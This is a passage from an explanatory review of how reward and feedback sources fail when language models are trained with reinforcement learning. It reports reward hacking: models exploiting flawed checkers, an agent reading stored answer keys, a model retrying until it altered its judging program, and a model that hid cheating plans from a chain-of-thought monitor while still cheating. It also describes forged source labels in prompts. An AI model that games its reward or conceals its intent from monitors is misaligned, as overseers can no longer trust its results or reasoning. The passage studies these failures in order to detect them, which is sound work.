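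Later work partly supports this finding. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which adding a fixed string to useful training documents helped a model answer questions about them. In that study, "useful" meant that the subject came up often, not that the documents were true. The original effect also appeared in other model families and grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

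The effect was small and the data were artificial. In most tests, the effect disappeared when the person's name was not the last word of the definition. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind a new name, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one. Tagging written critiques by source before training on them is a reasonable extension, but this experiment did not test it. Neither did the 2025 and 2026 studies described above, which tested labels in prompts.

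### When a label deserves trust

Deferring to a source label is useful only when the label tracks reliability and nobody can forge it. In a prompt, people can sometimes forge a label just by typing it. Shapira and colleagues found that models were particularly influenced by answers from a lookup tool, but most models followed an answer nearly as often when a user merely wrote that the tool had returned it.

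Even a modest share of forgeries can make a good label useless. Suppose again that genuine experts are right 90% of the time, but a share $s$ of the messages labelled "expert" come from someone who always gives the wrong answer. A labelled message is then right with probability $0.9(1-s)$. The model that was 70% sure of its answer should switch only if this probability is above 0.7, so it should stop switching when more than 22% of the labels are false.

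The program that assembles the prompt should therefore add the labels itself and remove anything resembling them from text that users or websites supply. It should also base each label on the source's measured accuracy on that type of question, because even a doctorate is a poor guide to a person's accuracy outside their field.

A developer can test whether the labels work by giving the model the same right and wrong feedback under different labels, on questions with an answer key, and counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it drops. A label is useful if, at the source's actual error rate, the additional corrections more than make up for the right answers lost.

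## Combining sources and checking them during training

Sources cheap enough to judge every answer make errors that a model can learn from, and sources reliable enough to avoid those errors usually cost too much to use on everything. Developers can combine them in this order:

1. Have a cheap source, such as an answer matcher or a small grader, judge every output.
2. Send the outputs on which it tends to fail to a stronger source.
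3. Throughout training, get trusted judgments of a random sample of outputs, and use them to measure the other sources.

### When a second source should overrule the first

The kind of error a cheap feedback source usually makes determines which of its verdicts need rechecking. Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so their rejections need rechecking. With lenient graders and sparse unit tests, the acceptances need rechecking because most of the errors are wrong answers that passed.

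Suppose the first source accepts a share $a_1$ of right answers and $b_1$ of wrong ones. A second source then rechecks the rejections, and accepts $a_2$ of the right answers among them and $b_2$ of the wrong ones. Together they have

$$J = (a_1 - b_1) + (1-a_1)\,a_2 - (1-b_1)\,b_2.$$

An answer matcher that accepts 78% of right answers and 1.2% of wrong ones has a J (the first rate minus the second) of 0.77. If a second source then accepts 60% of the right answers the matcher rejected and 5% of the wrong ones, J rises to 0.85. If it accepts 20% of those wrong answers instead, J falls to 0.70. The second source raises J only if it accepts the rejected right answers more than about 4.5 times as often as the rejected wrong ones (0.988 divided by 0.22). It must be more selective when the matcher misses fewer right answers. If the matcher already accepted 95% of them, the ratio would have to be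 about 20.

Some rejections should be final, even when the rejected version scores better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions and a program kept whichever version scored best. In one case, the rewriting model replaced a code-quality grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without any ratings, and the program recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Human scores happened to average close to 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the placeholder.

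Wahi's remedy is to let a mechanical rejection always override a model's approval. This is reasonable for rules that test a necessary condition, since a reply that lacks the required ratings is unusable whatever a grader thinks of it. A model should still be able to overrule an answer matcher, which only guesses at correctness and may reject a right answer because it is in a different notation. Wahi's evidence comes from prompts and small test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it illustrates the problem but gives only a rough measure of its size.

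### A small model for the rejected answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the appeal on answers that an answer matcher had rejected. Its analysis, cited earlier, covered 226,000 rejected answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that over 38% were right. An answer counted as right only if two larger models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases confirmed 199. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, which better handling of spaces and fractions would not fix.

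These errors did the most damage early in training. At one point, the matcher marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the questions, while the larger models did so on only 35%. The matcher had therefore made about 15% of the questions useless for GRPO. By the end of a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the matcher had wrongly rejected at least one answer on 46.7% of the questions.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks only the answers the matcher rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The similar arrangement that Huang and colleagues tested improved accuracy slightly less and slowed training much more. But Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers TinyV accepts. Developers need this figure most, because a model that learns to fool TinyV can earn a reward for any answer the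 matcher rejects. Huang and colleagues' specially trained helper failed in this way.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer can't remove a source's errors, it may still be possible to allow for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing so. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that the source accepts, the backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

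$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

The forward correction multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $1-a$ and the update for a rejected one by $-a$. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| | If accepted | If rejected | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Backward correction | 1.27 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0 |
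| Forward correction | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.75 |

On average, the backward correction recovers the rewards that a perfect checker would give. But it divides by J, so if J were 0.1, every verdict, including the wrong ones, would count ten times as much. The forward correction avoids this and doesn't need $b$, which is often hard to estimate. On average, it doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of right answers, but they still become more likely because it makes wrong answers less likely and the model's probabilities sum to one.

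The corrected numbers have to replace GRPO's usual advantages. Normalising them as GRPO does, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, would cancel the correction completely.

The developer also needs to estimate $a$. Cai and colleagues do this by sending a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small model such as TinyV. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are right and the checker accepts 500, of which 480 are right. The developer sends 50 of the 500 rejections to the small model, which accepts 12. Scaling up gives an estimate of 120 wrongly rejected answers. Cai and colleagues treat all the checker's acceptances as right, so the estimated share of right answers rejected is 120 out of 620, or 19.4%, close to the true 20%. Because a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, they average the estimates from recent training steps.

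The theoretical case for the correction is weaker than it looks, because the forward weights are the raw reward minus a constant, here 0.8, which leaves the gap between right and wrong answers unchanged at 0.75. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The practical results are positive but vary a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

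The forward correction fails on wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes. If half the references are of this kind, the checker accepts about half of all right answers, so an acceptance counts +0.5 and a rejection −0.5. Each time training reaches a question with a wrong reference, every right answer gets −0.5 and the model's most common mistake gets +0.5. The correction accounts for how common the errors are but not for which questions they affect. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed in a test by Zhu and Kang even when it was given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang also found that existing improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO on such data, and that only rechecking the labels helped.

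### A few outside labels added to a majority vote

Majority reward needs no labels, but it tends to collapse in long training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether providing correct answers for 20% of the problems could prevent this, and which problems to choose.

They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages. Take the earlier example of a question whose right answer is 12, although the model most often says 15. One list of ten advantages comes from rewarding 15 and another from rewarding 12, and the value of the label is the distance between the lists (the square root of the summed squared differences):

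| Answers of 15 | Answers of 12 | Other answers | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the model outputs 15 every time, all ten answers get the same reward under either label, so the correct label has no effect on training. A developer therefore has to buy labels while the model still sometimes gets the question right.

Calculating this value requires knowing the right answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts the value instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the majority answers that look most reliable. A second classifier picks the problems where having a label should make the most difference, and CARE drops the remaining problems from training. Both classifiers learn from the labels bought so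 far.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Source of reward | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Majority vote, labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
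| Labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling problems at random barely helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much the choice of problems matters. The random version still rewarded the majority answer on the other 80% of problems, even when it was wrong, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. The random version improved when Wang and colleagues trained it only on its labelled problems. When they used the answer key to choose the most valuable labels but kept every other majority answer, the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 39.5%, below CARE. A developer with few labels should probably stop rewarding doubtful majority answers before working out which problems to label.

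### Proofs in place of labels

In mathematics, a formal proof can replace a label. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each problem eight times, translated the most common answer into Lean and tried to prove it. If the proof succeeded, every answer that matched the proven one received a reward. If it failed, the majority answer received a very small penalty, and each of the other answers received more reward if other minority answers agreed with it. Trying to prove one answer per problem, instead of all eight, reduced the computation needed.

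| Average score on nine benchmarks | Majority vote | Proofs | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

This is the Lean system mentioned earlier, whose precision was only 84.5%. It accepted 88.0% of the right answers. A language-model grader had a precision of 75.9% and accepted 96.1% of the right answers. If 60% of the answers were right, J would be 0.64 for the Lean system and 0.50 for the grader.

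One comparison casts doubt on the size of the gains. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed, and the averages fell to 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2. They conclude that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. But rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same as a plain majority vote, which scored 32.6, 30.9 and 41.4. Unless the runs differed in some other way, chance alone can produce gaps of up to 7 points, which is larger than the gains from proofs.

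An outside check can be useful even if it is too unreliable to decide rewards alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that ran code to check answers. Only 25 to 39% of the answers it accepted were right, yet giving extra weight to the votes it supported beat a plain majority vote on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the votes it rejected made results worse.

### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

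A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient differently. For accept-or-reject judgments it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
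2. Estimate how often each rater accepts right outputs and how often wrong ones, using that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is right, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Suppose a good rater accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, two weaker raters accept 60% and 40%, and half of all outputs are right. The good rater rejects an output that both weaker raters accept. The odds that it is right are

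$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.25,$$

which is a probability of 20%. A majority vote would have accepted the output. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the good one.

The method assumes that raters err independently of one another, both on outputs that are right and on outputs that are wrong. If most of them miss the same kind of error, the method scores them as accurate and scores a rater who catches it as unreliable. This is a serious problem for panels of language models, and such weighting did little to improve Kohli's panel. The method suits a large pool of human raters better, especially if the developer adds some outputs with known answers to keep the estimates accurate.

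### Critiques that help people find errors

A model can also help a person judge, instead of voting alongside them. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. People compared critiques of these programs, whose bugs were already known, and OpenAI trained the model on their preferences.

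People preferred the model's critiques of naturally occurring errors to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. But the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A critic can therefore help human judges notice more faults, but the judges still have to be able to tell real faults from invented ones.

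Later work suggests that how well people judge depends on what they see. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studied people checking factual claims with a model's help. The help made them more accurate, but they relied on the model too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They judged better when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the model's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's also worked better than relying on either alone.

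### Why one test before training is not enough

A source's error rates depend on the answers it judges, and training changes those answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge the solutions without reference answers. Wrong answers from weak models were easier to catch than those from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that wrote them grew stronger.

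If a grader accepted 90% of right answers throughout, such a fall would lower its J from 0.58 to 0.07. The grader would look useful at the start and be nearly useless by the end, even though it had not changed.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the other error rate, the share of right answers that graders rejected. This was 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. If developers give a model harder problems as it improves, both error rates may therefore rise.

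Switching to a stronger grader doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which filtering strong models' answers with GPT-4o worked no better than filtering them with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

This study compares different models rather than one model at different points in training, so it can't show how fast a grader's reliability falls during a run. Measurements taken during training are rarer, but they also suggest that reliability falls. In one majority-reward run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak grader was wrong about a growing share of the criteria it newly credited.

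A source of feedback is still worth testing before training, because a test can rule out a bad one. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Above that level, accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how much the model will improve. A verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than the Math-Verify library in tests, but using it in training improved results by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify.

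### How often a trusted checker has to step in

If a cheap source of feedback has an error that the model can exploit, a developer can occasionally use a trusted source to set the rewards instead. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by alternating between a perfect checker and one with a deliberate flaw.

When the flaw alone would have caused a plateau, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough. Accuracy no longer levelled off early, though it rose more slowly than with a perfect checker throughout. When the flaw would have caused a collapse, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse. Preventing it required using the perfect checker every second step.

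In most cases, the models kept triggering the flaw but learned to combine the trigger with sound reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted everything they wrote, so the training steps that used it gave no signal, and the models learned only from the perfect checker.

This is an expensive way to deal with a known flaw. Each run had up to 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so using the trusted source every 10 steps takes up to 12,800 judgments, and using it every second step takes up to 64,000. At the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated for a professional's review, even 12,800 judgments would cost about $1.1 million, so the trusted source would have to be a program or a strong grader. A developer who has found the flaw should usually repair it instead. Trusted judgments are much more useful for detecting a flaw in the first place.

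### What to watch during training

A developer should track the trusted reward alongside the training reward, both error rates on the model's current answers, and results for each category of question. A few hundred trusted judgments at each checkpoint are enough for a useful estimate of the trusted reward and the error rates.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately gets more information from the same number of expert judgments. Suppose the source accepts 700 of 1,000 current answers, and an expert reviews 100 of the accepted answers and 100 of the rejected ones. The expert finds 20 wrong answers among the accepted and 10 right answers among the rejected. Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, that is 140 wrong answers accepted and 30 right ones rejected, so 590 answers are right and 410 are wrong. The source accepts 34% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, so J is 0.61. The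 trusted reward is 0.59, compared with a training reward of 0.70.

The change from one checkpoint to the next is usually more informative than the level:

| Symptom | Likely explanation | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards rise, but the trusted one rises slowly | Random errors or false negatives | Recheck a sample of rejections; train longer |
| The training reward is too high by a steady amount, and the trusted reward rises normally | False positives that the model isn't exploiting | Keep measuring |
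| The training reward nears its maximum while the trusted reward levels off | An exploitable error that is compatible with doing the task | Read the wrong answers that the source accepts |
| The training reward rises while the trusted reward falls | An exploitable error that teaches bad habits, or a wrong majority that is spreading | Stop, repair the source and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
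| The source rejects a growing share of right answers | Answers in forms, or on problems, that the source can't handle | Add a second source for rejections |
| The average is stable, but one category gets worse or the model stops answering it | The source rejects right answers in that category | Check its verdicts on answers the untrained model got right |

The last symptom is the easiest to miss, as with the capitals of former states in Yue and Vance's experiments.

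It also helps to sample several answers per question and record whether any is right. Gupta and Joshi report that training on wrong labels could leave a model less likely than it was before training to find a right answer in several attempts. They also warn against treating entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

A single good result doesn't rule out reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a pattern in which a model that can alter the program judging it tries to do so, fails and gives up, then later tries again and succeeds. A developer who sees the attempts stop should therefore still close the loophole.

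Wahi recommends raising a warning whenever the score on the training cases improves and the score on held-out cases doesn't. This is a good rule for large test sets, but on a set of 17 cases, a single case changes the score by about 6 percentage points, so many warnings would be due to chance. Wahi also plants cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. In one system, agents had passed every test by reading stored answer keys, when their real success rate was 68%.

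The trusted judgments must come from a source that the model being trained can't fool in the same way as the training grader. A bigger language model may not qualify, since the outputs that misled gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' study also misled GPT-4.1. People should read some outputs at every checkpoint, and a second model can help them choose which. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the rubric experiments with planted biases, an auditing model that did not see the grader's verdicts flagged all six runs in which the model being trained had exploited a bias.

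### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can reveal reward hacking that is not apparent from the answer, because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the graders whose scores count in training.

In an experiment published in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while another model read its chain of thought and penalised any plan to cheat. After enough training, the penalty stopped the model from mentioning cheating in its reasoning, but the model still cheated.

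If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, the grader can't tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. Developers can still have people or another model read the reasoning, as long as their findings don't affect the reward. Even then, the reasoning may stop accurately showing how the model reached its answer, because rewarding the answer also changes the weights that produce the reasoning.
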